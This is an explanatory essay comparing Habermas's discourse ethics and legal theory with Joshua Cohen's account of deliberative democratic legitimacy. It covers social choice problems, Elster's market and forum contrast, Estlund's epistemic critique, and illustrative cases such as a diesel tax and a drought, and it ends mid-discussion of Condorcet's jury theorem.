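# Habermas's Discourse Ethics and Joshua Cohen's Theory of Deliberative Democratic Legitimacy

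## Legitimacy, voting and public deliberation

Deliberative democracy is a family of theories in political philosophy about what makes a collective decision legitimately binding. Its defenders hold that citizens must reason together in public, as free and equal people, as well as vote. Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher and social theorist, and Joshua Cohen, an American political philosopher, wrote the two main statements of this view. John Rawls, the American author of *A Theory of Justice*, and the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson developed closely related accounts of the reasons citizens owe one another when they disagree.

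Most of the main works appeared within about thirteen years. Habermas published his essays on discourse ethics, a theory of how people can justify moral norms to one another, in 1983. An essay on political legitimacy by the French political theorist Bernard Manin appeared in English in 1987, and Niesen (2025), in *La délibération politique, by Bernard Manin*, counts it among the founding texts of the field. Cohen's "Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy" followed in 1989, Habermas's book on law and democracy, *Between Facts and Norms*, in 1992, Rawls's *Political Liberalism* in 1993, and Gutmann and Thompson's *Democracy and Disagreement* in 1996. Habermas was still writing for German newspapers in November 2025; he died in March 2026, aged 96 (Pensky 2026, *Jürgen Habermas*).

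### What legitimacy is

Legitimacy is the right of a decision or a government to bind people, including those who think the decision mistaken. Suppose a parliament raises the tax on diesel, and a driver who thinks the tax foolish and voted against the party that introduced it still has to pay. The threat of a fine may explain why she pays, but legitimacy concerns whether the parliament has a right to demand the money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), some philosophers think legitimacy justifies the force behind a law, while others think it justifies authority, which most of them believe brings a duty to obey.

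A legitimate law can be unjust. The diesel tax may fall hardest on poor people in villages without buses, but it still binds them until parliament repeals it. For Rawls, legitimacy is a weaker standard than justice, so unjust institutions can be legitimate, but just institutions always are. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit rejects the second claim. He holds that justice depends on what social order a state imposes and legitimacy on how the state imposes it, so a benevolent dictator could run a just order without having the right to do so.

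Legality is narrower than legitimacy. A statute is legal when lawmakers followed the rules for making statutes, even if those rules are indefensible. The whites-only parliament of apartheid South Africa, for example, passed its racial laws by the proper procedure. The British political theorist David Beetham treated legal validity as only one of three requirements for legitimate power. The other two, according to Saward (2000) in *Less than meets the eye*, are shared beliefs that support the rules and the express consent of the people under them.

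Public belief in a regime doesn't make it legitimate either, because a government that owns every newspaper can manufacture that belief, and an oppressed minority can be right to withhold it. The German sociologist Max Weber, by contrast, called a regime legitimate when its subjects have faith in it, whether from tradition, a leader's charisma or trust in legality. His concept helps explain why some regimes outlast others.

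### Adding up preferences

The simplest democratic answer to the driver is that her side lost a fair vote. Aggregation means making a collective decision by combining people's preferences as they stand, usually by voting. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of such methods, starts from a fixed set of people, a fixed set of options and each person's ranking of those options. Elster (1986) stresses in *The Market and the Forum* that the theory takes these rankings as given, unaffected by the political process.

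The approach is attractive because nobody has to judge whose wishes are worthy, and everyone counts once. In 1952 the American mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, simple majority rule is the only method that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds in the right direction when a voter changes her mind, with one changed vote enough to break a tie.

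A third option spoils this. Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, takes a country at war that can escalate, end the war or carry on as before. Reduce his three groups of citizens to three voters, with these rankings:

| Voter | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | Escalate | End the war | Carry on |
| Dove | End the war | Carry on | Escalate |
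| Centrist | Carry on | Escalate | End the war |

If the three citizens vote on the options in pairs, each vote is decided by two to one. Escalating beats ending the war, because the all-or-nothing voter and the centrist prefer it. Ending the war beats carrying on, with the votes of the all-or-nothing voter and the dove. But carrying on beats escalating, because the dove and the centrist prefer it. The majority therefore has no consistent ranking, even though each voter does, and whatever the government does, two of the three citizens will think the same alternative would have been better. This is called a majority cycle, or Condorcet's paradox, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it.

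A chairman can exploit a cycle in majority preferences by choosing the order of votes. If the first vote is between escalating and ending the war, escalating wins and then loses to carrying on. If it is between ending the war and carrying on, ending the war wins and then loses to escalating. If it is between carrying on and escalating, carrying on wins and then loses to ending the war. The option left out of the first vote always wins, so the order determines the outcome even though the voters' opinions stay the same.

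The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. He considered methods that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. He required such a method to respect unanimous preferences, to compare two options only by how people rank those two, and to let no single person dictate the result. No method can meet these conditions and also produce a consistent collective ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.

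In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the American political scientist William Riker rejected populism, by which he meant the view that laws should express the will of the people as voting reveals it. Cycles were one of his grounds. The other, which Mackie singles out in *Is Democracy Impossible?*, was that different voting systems can produce different results from the same preferences. Suppose four of nine voters rank A over B over C, three rank B over C over A, and two rank C over B over A. If the candidate with the most first places wins, A is elected with four. If the top two go to a runoff, C's two supporters move to B, who wins by five to four. The voters' preferences are the same in both cases, so it is hard to say which winner "the people" wanted. Riker concluded that there is no popular will for voting to discover. Populism fails, in his words, "not because it is morally wrong,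 but merely because it is empty." He thought that elections still let citizens throw out their rulers, and that democrats should expect little more from them.

Gerry Mackie, Riker's most thorough critic, argues that the examples show only what is logically possible and that real electorates seldom produce cycles. For some questions, a mathematical result supports him. If the options lie along a line, like rates of a single tax, and each voter prefers options nearer to her favourite, then the median voter's favourite cannot lose to any other option. *Deliberative democracy*, a short summary of work by Christian List and colleagues (2013), presents this as a way to avoid Riker's conclusion, because cycles cannot occur once enough voters rank the options along such a line, and many deliberative democrats hope that discussion will lead voters to do so.

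When three people divide a sum of money by majority vote, however, two of them can always gain at the expense of the third. An equal split loses to a proposal that gives the first two half each, which in turn loses to one that gives the first person 60 per cent and the third 40. Ingham adds that Mackie wrongly infers agreement from stability, since a committee may stop voting and keep its decision while a majority of its members still prefer some alternative. He also finds no solid evidence that discussion eliminates cycles. Because budgets are a large part of politics, Riker's premise looks sounder than his critics allow.

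In *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory*, Ingham (2018) imagines an election in which the candidates are honest, the voters are informed and have argued seriously with one another, nobody suffers from political inequality, and the officials count the votes accurately. The voters' preferences still form a cycle. If an outcome is legitimate only when no majority prefers another, then no candidate can legitimately win, although nobody has done anything wrong. Ingham takes this as a reason to give up the principle. Legitimacy seems to depend on the institutions and on how people behave in them, and much less on whether the result matches some prior popular will. This answers Riker's challenge to democratic legitimacy, but it leaves open which features of the process matter beyond fairness, which is not enough alone because a coin toss is also fair.

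### The market and the forum

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, had a different objection to aggregation, which would hold even if cycles never occurred. He argued that it treats citizens as shoppers, when a choice that governs other people needs a justification that can be offered to them. Someone who buys pears instead of apples chooses between outcomes that differ only in how they affect her, so she doesn't have to explain her choice to anyone. But a citizen who votes on the route of a new road is also choosing for the people whose houses stand in its way. They can object to her preference, and she can't answer them by saying only that she likes that route better.

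A method that only counts preferences ignores why people hold them. The fox in the fable decides that the grapes are sour because he cannot reach them, so under such a method, keeping them from him does not count as a loss. People with few prospects may lower their hopes in the same way, and a vote then counts their resignation as contentment. A spiteful wish that one's neighbours should have less also counts as much as a wish for a hospital. Elster grants that aggregation can stop people from dumping garbage in one another's backyards, but it does nothing to stop them from dumping it on future generations, who have no vote.

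Estlund (1993), in *Who's Afraid of Deliberative Democracy?*, complained that legal scholars were presenting the contrast between deliberation and aggregation as one between reason and power, which leaves no decent person to defend aggregation. That framing flatters deliberation too much, because preferences can be generous. A voter who never explains herself to anyone may care more about the homeowners than an eloquent opponent does. Elster's argument still holds, because under pure aggregation even a kind voter does not have to answer to the people her vote affects.

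Elster reconstructed from Habermas two steps by which public argument might improve what people want. First, in a debate about the common good, nobody can defend a proposal merely by saying that it suits him, so he has to find reasons that speak to others. Second, after giving such reasons for long enough, he comes to believe them. The first step is fairly secure, but the second is a psychological claim that Elster doubted, because a group that stands to gain from a tax cut can sincerely adopt whatever economic theory shows that the cut benefits everyone. He also pointed out that discussion takes time and rarely ends in unanimity. People must eventually vote, so public argument can supplement the aggregation of preferences but never replace it.

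### The citizen who was not persuaded

Deliberative theories hold, in their simplest form, that a decision binds people because they could first reason about it together as equals. Manin located the source of legitimacy in the process by which citizens form their wills, "that is, deliberation itself", while Cohen located it in what equals could agree to by free reasoning. Neither account needs a popular will that already exists before deliberation, which Riker could not find. But deliberation does not rule out voting cycles. Ingham notes that sincere judgments about the common good can produce them just as selfish preferences can.

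Saward challenges deliberative democrats to say whether a decision could be democratically legitimate without a fair vote open to every adult. If they say yes, they are hardly democrats, and if they say no, then much of the legitimacy they credit to deliberation comes from voting. The sensible reply is to say no and claim less for deliberation. Voting is necessary, and deliberation adds something that a vote without it lacks. This addition has to matter to the losers in particular, because the winners already have what they wanted.

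If the driver went to the public hearings, argued against the diesel tax, listened to the other side, lost, and still thinks she was right, why should all that reasoning bind her? Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in the eighteenth century that a properly conducted vote reveals what the common good requires. The losers discover that they were mistaken about it, and in obeying the law they follow their own corrected will. This answer is ingenious but asks a great deal of the driver, because she has to treat the count itself as proof that she was wrong.

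Rawls's idea of reasonable pluralism explains why she may decline. People who reason in good faith and treat one another as equals continue to disagree about how to live. Better information or conduct might end disagreements that come from ignorance or bad faith, but disagreement among reasonable people persists because the evidence on large questions is mixed and people with different lives weigh the same considerations differently. Free societies produce more of this disagreement over time, and only force could hold everyone to a single creed.

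Legitimacy therefore cannot rest on one shared religion or philosophy. If the state closes shops on Sundays because God commanded it, a Hindu or an atheist has been given no reason to accept the law. The same applies to secular doctrines, since a citizen who reasonably rejects utilitarianism has been given no reason to accept a law justified only on the ground that it maximizes happiness. A believer may reply that her doctrine is true, and perhaps it is, but her opponents say the same of theirs, which leaves open what entitles any of them to rule the others. Rawls responded by looking for public reasons that do not depend on any one such doctrine.

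Manin's answer to the losers changed over the years. In the 1987 essay he held that a majority after deliberation reflects the greater strength of one set of arguments. Niesen asks how this could confer legitimacy, since "strength" here is an empirical matter and implies nothing about who is right. Later Manin put more weight on respect, because deliberation forces the majority to hear the minority and to justify itself in terms that others could accept. The driver has some reason to value that. But when a landlord listens patiently to a tenant before raising the rent, nobody thinks that listening gave him the right to raise it. The decision can bind the driver only because of the reasons she heard or the terms on which she could dispute them, and its authority cannot presuppose a creed she rejects. Habermas looked for that authority in the rules that people already accept whenever they argue.

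## Habermas: from the rules of argument to legitimate law

A farmer who tells her neighbour that the river is falling commits herself to giving reasons if he doubts it. If he does, and they try to settle the question by reasons alone, they have entered what Habermas calls discourse. He thinks people can argue in the same way about norms, which are general rules about how to act, such as one that forbids damming the river in a drought. He tried to show that anyone who argues like this has already accepted certain rules of argument, and that a test for moral norms follows from them. Later he extended the idea to law.

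### What people take for granted when they argue

Habermas borrowed a list of these rules from the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy. Anyone who can speak and act may take part. Everyone may question or introduce any assertion, and express attitudes, desires and needs. Nobody may use coercion, inside the discussion or outside it, to stop others from exercising these rights. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Habermas, James Gordon Finlayson and Dafydd Huw Rees note that the list is only a sample and that he never gave a complete one. Habermas also assumed that people who argue respect ordinary logic and say what they believe.

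Real arguments break these rules all the time, but Habermas argues that people who break them can't admit it and still claim to have convinced anyone. Doing so would be a performative contradiction, a statement whose content conflicts with what the speaker does in making it. "It is raining, but I don't believe it" is an example, because someone who asserts that it is raining presents herself as believing it. A water board would also contradict itself if it announced that it had convinced itself that its rule was fair to downstream farmers by locking them out of the hall. A board that shuts out its critics hasn't found out whether its view survives criticism.

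The test shows only that speakers rely on a rule, but Habermas's colleague Karl-Otto Apel tried to derive a minimal ethics directly from the presuppositions of argument. Habermas came to reject the derivation because people who can't deny a rule while they argue may still ignore it once they stop arguing.

In the early 1970s Habermas used the term "ideal speech situation" for conditions in which everyone may speak and question freely and only the better argument has force. Many readers took this for a utopia that a society might one day reach, and he later thought the phrase misleading. No discussion fully meets the conditions, if only because time is limited. He kept the weaker claim that people who argue have to assume the conditions are met well enough, and that they have reason to reopen the question if they discover the conditions were not. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*,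 lists four such assumptions: the discussion excludes nobody who could contribute something relevant, everyone has an equal chance to speak, the speakers mean what they say, and no coercion affects whether they answer yes or no.

### Two principles and a drought

According to the discourse principle, or (D), a norm is valid only if everyone possibly affected could agree to it in rational discourse. Agreeing here means being convinced. If the upstream farmers accept a rule because the downstream farmers have threatened to block the only road, they have made a bargain, which doesn't count as agreement in this sense.

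(D) doesn't specify how the farmers should argue for a moral norm, so Habermas added the universalization principle (U). Under (U), a moral norm is valid only if everyone concerned could freely accept the effects that general observance of it would foreseeably have on each person's interests. He compared the principle's role to that of induction in science, which researchers use to get from single observations to a general law.

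Suppose vegetable growers upstream and orchard owners downstream each use 50 units of water in a normal summer, and a drought leaves 60 for both. Under one proposal, whoever is nearest the source takes what he needs. If everyone follows it, the growers take 50 units, the orchards get 10, and the trees die. The orchard owners can't freely accept that. An equal split gives each side 30, but the trees need 40 to survive. A dead orchard takes years to replace, while a grower can sow lettuce again in spring. So someone proposes 40 units for the trees and 20 for the vegetables, with the orchard owners paying the growers for the lost harvest.

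(U) also covers the side effects of general observance, so the farmers must ask what would happen if everybody relied on this rule for years. Growers would plant trees to get the protected share, and in the next drought the trees might need more water than the river carries. The farmers therefore limit the protection to trees already in the ground. Habermas later reworded (U) to include people's values as well as their interests. If a family regards its orchard as something it holds for its grandchildren, money for dead trees doesn't make up for the loss. The amended rule passes if everyone affected, including the town that drinks from the river, could freely accept its effects and prefer them to those of the known alternatives.

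Under the categorical imperative of Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, a person may act only on a principle that she could will as a universal law. She can apply this test alone. An upstream grower, for example, can imagine herself downstream, but she will probably picture the kind of bad year she has known, with one harvest lost. Habermas argues that Kant could trust the imagination only because he tacitly assumed that people live in much the same conditions and want much the same things. Where they don't, each person has to test the norm from her own understanding of herself and the world, and the others have to hear what she finds.

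But nobody can assemble everyone a norm affects, and some of them aren't born yet. Habermas therefore lets the people present speak for the absent by imagining their point of view. Finlayson and Rees conclude that the difference from Kant's solitary test then almost disappears. This goes too far in the river example, because the orchard owners are in the room and can correct the grower's mistake about trees. The objection does hold for future generations, who can't be there to correct such mistakes.

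The philosopher Christopher McMahon objected to the idea of judging norms jointly. (U) might mean that each person judges separately and all reach the same judgment, but Habermas seems to want a single judgment that the group makes together. In that case, each farmer has to withhold her verdict until the others have given theirs, so nobody has a reason to give one. Joint judgment also makes it hard to criticize anyone who breaks the norm. If the norm is valid only while everyone accepts it, a grower who rejects it and opens his sluice at night has made it invalid, so nobody can tell him he did wrong.

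Habermas can answer that a norm's validity depends on whether everyone *could* accept it, whatever the grower does tonight. But each person can try to judge this for herself after listening to the others. Discussion is then the best way to find out whether a norm is valid, but not part of what makes it valid. This view looks easier to defend, although Habermas would resist it. He holds that agreement on a moral norm helps to make it valid, whereas agreement about a fact only indicates that a statement is true.

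### The derivation of (U)

In 1983 Habermas proposed to derive (U) from two premises:

1. Anyone who argues seriously accepts the rules of discourse.
2. Anyone who argues about a norm knows, at least in a weak sense, what it means to justify one.
3. Therefore anyone who argues about a norm already accepts (U).

Habermas later explained the intuition behind it. If nobody is shut out and all have equal rights to speak, only reasons that give equal weight to everyone's interests can influence the result. If nobody lies or applies pressure, only reasons can lead people to accept a norm. Under these conditions, people accept norms freely and together.

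The problem is the step from an equal right to speak to equal weight for interests. Geologists follow the same rules of discourse when they argue about the age of a rock, and nobody infers that a date is correct only if everyone could accept its effects on their interests. So whatever is special about norms has to come from the second premise. Suppose a nobleman thinks a norm is justified when it fits an order laid down by God, with lords above peasants. He can let the peasants question him, answer sincerely and threaten nobody, and still deny that their interests count as much as his. If justifying a norm means showing that each person affected could accept it, the premise excludes his view, but it already contains most of (U). If it means less than that, (U) doesn't follow. Finlayson and Rees report that none of the critics thinks the derivation works, and that among Habermas's followers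 the American philosopher William Rehg is the only possible exception.

Rehg tried to repair the argument by adding the assumption that, roughly, people turn to discourse when their interests conflict, they need a common norm, and they want to reach it by argument. This explains why effects on interests matter to farmers and not to geologists. It is less helpful with the nobleman, who also wants the conflict to end in agreement, but on what he takes to be the true order.

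Seyla Benhabib, a Turkish-American philosopher, thought (U) redundant and defended (D) from two openly moral premises. Universal respect gives everyone capable of speech and action a right to join the moral conversation, and egalitarian reciprocity gives them all the same rights within it. The nobleman can reject these premises without contradicting himself, so Benhabib cannot refute him this way, but she can at least say exactly where they disagree.

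By the 1990s, Habermas himself had partly retreated. He started from (D) and presented (U) as a hypothesis. He described a community whose shared way of life has broken down. Its members don't want to settle their conflicts by violence or mere compromise, and they can't agree on what a good life is either. All they still share is the practice of arguing, so they look there for a standard, and they keep (U) as long as it proves useful and has no counterintuitive results. Habermas worried that the hypothesis might reflect European prejudices, so he still wanted to support it by appealing to the presuppositions of argument and a theory of how societies modernize. The critical theorist Amy Allen objects that this theory reintroduces the prejudice because it treats European modernity as more advanced than other ways of life.

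Habermas rejected the charge that he had assumed morality in order to prove it. He replied that the rules of discourse are duties of argument, not moral duties, because they govern how people exchange reasons and don't bind them outside the discussion. This answers the charge of circularity but makes (U) harder to derive, since rules with less moral content support fewer moral conclusions. At most, Habermas can show that people who have already resolved to settle their common norms by convincing everyone affected have good reason to adopt something like (U).

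### From moral norms to statutes

Even if the farmers' drought rule is valid and the upstream grower knows it, he may still open his sluice at night. Habermas concedes that moral insight motivates people only weakly, with little but a bad conscience to back it. Law can make up for this weakness because the state enforces it even against unwilling people. In *Between Facts and Norms*, Habermas asked what makes such enforceable rules legitimate.

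For this purpose, Habermas changed (D) to make it neutral between morality and law. It now covers every norm of action and leaves open what kinds of reasons may produce agreement. If it were a moral principle, parliament could pass only statutes that are equally good for everyone, and very few are. The case for a reservoir, for example, may depend on engineers' cost estimates, the kind of landscape citizens want to live in, and a deal between farmers and the power company. (U) applies (D) to moral norms. For law, Habermas formulated the principle of democracy, according to which a statute is legitimate only if all citizens could assent to it in a discursive process of legislation that is itself legally constituted.

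A moral norm has to be acceptable to everyone it concerns, wherever they live, but the reservoir statute has to be acceptable to the citizens of one state, who may appeal to their own traditions and compromise. Habermas (1999) called compromises "the core of politics" in "Between Facts and Norms", an article with the same title as the book. He also pointed out that morality begins with what people owe one another, whereas modern law begins with liberties, areas in which people may do as they like.

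Habermas held that legitimate laws must not contradict basic moral principles, but also that the democratic procedure is the only source of a law's legitimacy. Finlayson and Rees see a difficulty in holding both. If a parliament followed the procedure faultlessly and passed a law permitting slavery, the law would fail a moral test that did not come from the procedure. Habermas answered that morality enters the law from within, through the basic rights in a constitution. This answer helps only if he can show that these rights are part of democracy itself.

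The principle of democracy must also allow for voting, since citizens never all agree on anything. Habermas describes the democratic process as a combination of discussion, a decision rule (usually majority rule) that ends it, and legal procedures that regulate both. Together they support a presumption that the outcome is rationally acceptable. *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation* (Habermas 2022) goes further and calls consensus in public debate "in any case unattainable". People who think they are right argue all the harder. Citizens do need to agree on the basic idea of the constitution, that they obey only laws they have given themselves. Otherwise an outvoted minority would have no reason to submit, even temporarily.

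On this account, the driver who lost the vote on the diesel tax has to believe only that the procedure gave good arguments a fair chance and that she can challenge the result later, not that the tax is right. This requirement is much more modest than the assent of all citizens, and more plausible.

### Private and public autonomy

Private autonomy is the freedom to live one's own life, and public autonomy is the freedom to take part in making the law. Liberals have usually put private rights first, as a barrier against tyrannical majorities. Republicans, in a tradition that goes back to Aristotle, have put self-government first. Habermas argued that private and public autonomy presuppose each other, so neither has priority.

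Citizens who want to govern themselves by law need a legal system. A legal system consists of persons who hold enforceable rights, and anyone who holds such rights has some private autonomy, an area in which she needn't explain herself to anyone. If citizens voted to abolish private autonomy altogether, they would therefore abolish their own status as legal persons, which they need in order to vote.

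Private autonomy depends on public autonomy because somebody has to decide what equal liberty means. Legislators must treat like cases alike, and Habermas argues that they can't know which cases are alike until the people concerned have debated their own needs in public. Many countries, for example, once barred women from night work in factories to protect them. The bans also kept women out of jobs some of them wanted, and women without a vote had little chance to make legislators see the protection as a restriction.

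Habermas derived five groups of basic rights from (D) and the form of modern law: equal individual liberties, membership in the political community, access to legal remedies, political participation, and the living conditions needed to use the other rights. He regarded the liberties, membership rights and legal remedies as placeholders that citizens have to fill in for their own circumstances. Cohen objected that the premises are too thin to yield such substantive rights. The argument looks stronger as a case against ranking the two kinds of autonomy than as a source of particular rights. A state could give its citizens property, courts and the vote but ban a minority's religion, and it would still have a legal system.

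### Public debate and parliament

Millions of people can't hold one discussion, so Habermas divided deliberation into two tracks. On the informal track, citizens, associations and journalists argue without a common agenda or a binding vote. On the formal track, which also includes the courts and the administration, parliament debates and decides under fixed procedures. Suppose villagers without buses find that the diesel tax hits them hardest. They form an association, a newspaper prints their stories, and a member of parliament raises the matter in committee. Parliament then grants an exemption or explains why it won't.

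Habermas says that the public has only influence. Elected bodies turn that influence into what he calls communicative power, and statutes turn communicative power into the administrative power of officials. He describes citizens as besieging the political system without intending to conquer it. Public debate can be unrestrained because it does not directly produce binding decisions.

In 1999 the American political theorist William Scheuerman objected that Habermas had not explained the link between the tracks. Habermas's earlier social theory described state administration as a system that runs on power and largely without norms, so it is hard to see how arguments could steer it. Habermas also said little about where in the institutions the conversion takes place, or how. Members of parliament might help the villagers because their argument was good, or only because the villages lie in marginal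 constituencies, in which case the exemption would not result from public reasoning.

Habermas's use of the term "communicative power" adds to the problem, because it contains what Flynn, in *Communicative Power in Habermas’s Theory of Democracy*, finds to be a crucial ambiguity. If public debate already generates such power, parliament has to treat that debate as more than opinion it may ignore, but if only elected bodies generate it, the villagers depend on their representatives to listen.

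In *What's Left?*, Scheuerman (2023) withdrew some of his criticism, conceding that he had paid too little attention to Habermas's method of reconstructing ideals already present in existing institutions instead of designing new ones. But he stands by his complaint that Habermas pushed the criticism of capitalism to the margins. That complaint affects the link between the tracks, because a fuel company's lobbyists can reach the committee without passing through public debate. Habermas never denied that the real circulation of power departs widely from his model. In the 2022 essay he added that voters must be able to recognize a connection between their votes and what the government does. He partly blamed the storming of the United States Capitol in January 2021 on decades in which political elites had disappointed that expectation. This requirement tells citizens what to look for, but it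 still doesn't explain how good arguments in public debate come to shape legislation.

The essay, which also appears in his book *A New Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (2022), is mainly about damage to the informal track. Newspapers and broadcasters employ people to select and check what reaches the public, whereas digital platforms let everyone publish without this selection and checking. Habermas compares the change to the introduction of printing, which made everyone a potential reader long before everyone could read. Platforms have made everyone a potential author, but people have yet to learn that role, and some withdraw into groups where they hear only their own side. In Germany, printed newspapers and magazines reached 60 per cent of people in 2005 and 22 per cent in 2020. Among those aged 14 to 29, the figure fell from 40 per cent to 6 per cent.

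These figures measure what people use, not how well they reason, and Habermas admits he can offer only educated conjectures about the quality of public opinion. He also cites a European survey that gives some reassurance, in which 77 per cent of respondents at the end of 2019 named television as a main source of national political news and only 20 per cent named social media. His worry still matters for his theory, because a debate in parliament can't replace the one citizens were supposed to have with each other. A driver who has followed the diesel tax only among other angry drivers may never have heard from the people who live beside the motorway.

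## Cohen: free and reasoned agreement among equals

Habermas started from argument in general and came to democracy later, whereas Cohen started from democracy. Cohen (1989), in *Deliberación y legitimidad democrática*, the Spanish translation of "Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy", describes an association whose members settle their common affairs by public deliberation. He presents this as a political ideal in its own right that need not be derived from fairness or equal respect. His essay begins by explaining why he thinks Rawls's attempt to derive a very similar ideal from fairness fails.

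### What fairness leaves out

Cohen wanted to keep three features of the democracy Rawls describes in *A Theory of Justice*. First, citizens and parties argue about the public good instead of pressing their own group's interests. Second, citizens are visibly equal in politics whatever their wealth, which may require public money for parties, progressive taxes and limits on private political spending. Third, taking part in politics supports people's self-respect and helps them acquire a sense of justice.

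Rawls modelled fairness with the original position, an imagined meeting where people choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. He argued, among other things, that political institutions should reproduce the equal representation that everyone has at this meeting. Cohen objects that fair bargaining between interest groups would reproduce it equally well. For example, dockers, shopkeepers and pensioners might have equal strength on a port's council. The dockers support free parking for shoppers in return for a new canteen, and the dockers and shopkeepers give the pensioners cheaper trams in return for their votes. Nobody has cheated, so if politics only has to be fair, there is nothing to criticize, even though no group asked what would be good for the port.

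Rawls can reply that councillors who aren't looking for just policies are unlikely to find them. Cohen considers this reply too indirect because it treats public argument as a means to just results. The case for public argument then rests on speculative psychology and sociology, as utilitarian defences of liberty do. If someone invented a bargaining scheme that reliably produced just policies, Rawls's argument would give the port no reason to prefer debate. Cohen thinks debate would still matter, because it is the proper way for equals to make decisions together. That is plausible, but he offers little argument to someone who cares only about results.

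### The ideal procedure

The members of Cohen's association expect it to last, and they disagree about how to live. They regard one another as able to give reasons and act on them, and they treat free deliberation among equals as the basis of legitimacy. They also want everyone to be able to see that their decisions come from deliberation. Cohen makes this more definite by describing an ideal deliberative procedure, in which people set an agenda, propose solutions with reasons, and settle on one.

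Suppose a town has to decide what to do with an empty hospital. Its deliberation is free if the participants consider themselves bound only by the results and preconditions of their deliberation. They can consider the founder's wish that the building always serve the sick, but that wish doesn't settle the matter. They must also expect to be able to carry out their decision, and regard having reached it through deliberation as sufficient reason to do so.

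Deliberation is reasoned if people have to give reasons for proposing, supporting or criticizing a plan, and expect those reasons to decide whether it is adopted. So a developer, for example, can't win approval by hinting that he'll take his business elsewhere.

Equality has a formal and a substantive part. People are formally equal if the rules are the same for everyone, so that anybody can add to the agenda, propose a plan or criticize one, and all have an equal say in the decision. They are substantively equal if the existing distribution of power and money doesn't affect their chances to contribute. A cleaner who works evenings may have the same right to speak as the developer, but she can't use it if the town always meets in the evening. Participants also don't have to accept existing rights as fixed, except those that free deliberation among equals requires. For example, they can ask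 whether the developer should own the land around the hospital.

Finally, the participants aim at consensus by looking for reasons that would persuade everyone committed to deciding in this way. Cohen admits that they may not find any, even under ideal conditions, in which case they vote under some form of majority rule. He denies that this turns the procedure back into aggregation, because people who have looked for reasons that others could accept will probably vote differently from people who have not.

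This partly depends on the psychological claim, which Elster doubted, that giving reasons in public changes what people want. Cohen expects that someone who wants to be as rich as possible may come to want only as much wealth as his fellow citizens find acceptable. But he adds the condition, which rarely holds, that the rich can't protect their wealth by other means.

Cohen also thinks deliberation protects autonomy. Elster's fox stops wanting the grapes he can't reach, without noticing that his desire has changed. Cohen adds the case of Stoic slaves, who deliberately train themselves to want only what a slave can have. They have thought about their desires, but slavery left them no alternative. The ideal procedure addresses this by removing subordination, so that no one has to fit their desires to a master's power.

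Cohen intends the procedure as a model that real institutions should mirror as far as they can, not as another original position in which imaginary people choose the constitution. The town applies it by checking whether its own meetings are free, reasoned and equal, and changing them where they aren't, rather than by working out which planning law ideal deliberators would select. The institutions have to come first, because without them people can't deliberate as equals and may not even want to.

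### Two laws and the word "could"

Cohen considers a decision legitimate if and only if it "could be the object of free and reasoned agreement among equals" (quoted in Dryzek's *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus*, 2006). The word "could" refers to a possible agreement, which creates a problem, as two examples show.

A parliament passes a law without debate that requires landlords to fit smoke alarms. Landlords and tenants who reasoned as equals could easily agree to it, since the alarms are cheap and save lives. The same parliament then spends two years considering a bill to halve the minimum wage for workers born abroad. Committees hear hundreds of witnesses, including foreign-born workers, and the bill passes by a large majority, even though those workers could not accept it as equals of everyone else.

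Taken literally, the criterion makes the alarm law legitimate and the wage law illegitimate. It is right about the wage law, because two years of hearings don't entitle a majority to treat people as inferiors. But its approval of the alarm law is awkward for a deliberative democrat. If possible agreement is enough, a sensible official could write such laws alone, and parliament would not need to deliberate.

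Cohen answers that participants may reject a proposal that nobody has defended with acceptable reasons, even if somebody could have. Collective decisions must result from deliberation as well as fit what citizens want. A landlord can therefore complain that nobody gave him a reason for the alarm law, although a good one existed. Deliberation also helps form the preferences that a decision should respect. A debate might have led tenants in old wooden houses to ask for fire escapes first.

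This is a good account of why people should want the debate, but it doesn't fit the words "if and only if", because the alarm law already satisfies the criterion without any debate. Cohen's view works better if it requires both that equals could agree to a law and that the law comes from institutions that resemble the ideal procedure closely enough. Parliament can then make the alarm law legitimate by debating and confirming it, whereas no amount of debate will make the wage law legitimate.

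The two requirements may conflict. Cristina Lafont points out that a commitment to deliberation may not always be compatible with a commitment to democracy, so a theorist might have to decide which comes first. Twelve well-briefed citizens may come closer to free and reasoned agreement than an electorate of millions, but the rest of the electorate would have had no part in the decision.

### A coin toss and a mistaken majority

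The American philosopher David Estlund takes Cohen's criterion as evidence that Cohen cares about getting the right answer. In *The Epistemic Dimension of Democratic Authority*, Estlund (1997) quotes a version from another of Cohen's 1989 papers that has "would" instead of "could". The "would" version is stricter, since equals could agree to several plans for the hospital but would perhaps settle on only one. On either version, what ideal deliberators accept is logically independent of what a real parliament decides. Real institutions that mirror the ideal should then tend to reach the results that ideal deliberation would reach. Estlund calls such a view epistemic, meaning that it values a procedure partly for its tendency to produce decisions that are correct by an independent standard. He notes that this conflicts with Cohen's remark that "what is good is fixed by deliberation, not prior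 to it", unless Cohen means ideal deliberation.

Estlund thinks every deliberative democrat needs some such standard. If a fair procedure were enough to make a decision binding, a coin toss between two options would do, since nothing could be fairer. Adding a debate doesn't help, because citizens could argue for a year and then draw lots among all the proposals that still had at least one supporter. Most people would object that this wastes the debate, but they couldn't base that objection on fairness alone.

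A defender of fairness can answer that voting, unlike a coin flip, tends to select what most people think best. In terms of Kenneth May's theorem, a coin flip treats voters alike and options alike but doesn't respond when a voter changes her mind. Estlund would ask why the number of supporters should matter if their judgment doesn't help identify what is right. The defender could reply that ignoring a person's considered vote is disrespectful even when she is wrong. This reply has some force, and Estlund moves past it rather quickly.

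He is more convincing about the opposite view, that a decision binds because it is correct. Rousseau held this view, so he had to tell outvoted citizens they had been mistaken. A theorem of Condorcet's seems to support Rousseau. Suppose each voter has a 55 per cent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, independently of the others. The majority among 101 such voters is right about 84 per cent of the time, and the majority among 1,001 is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. This raises the question of whether the losers should change their minds.

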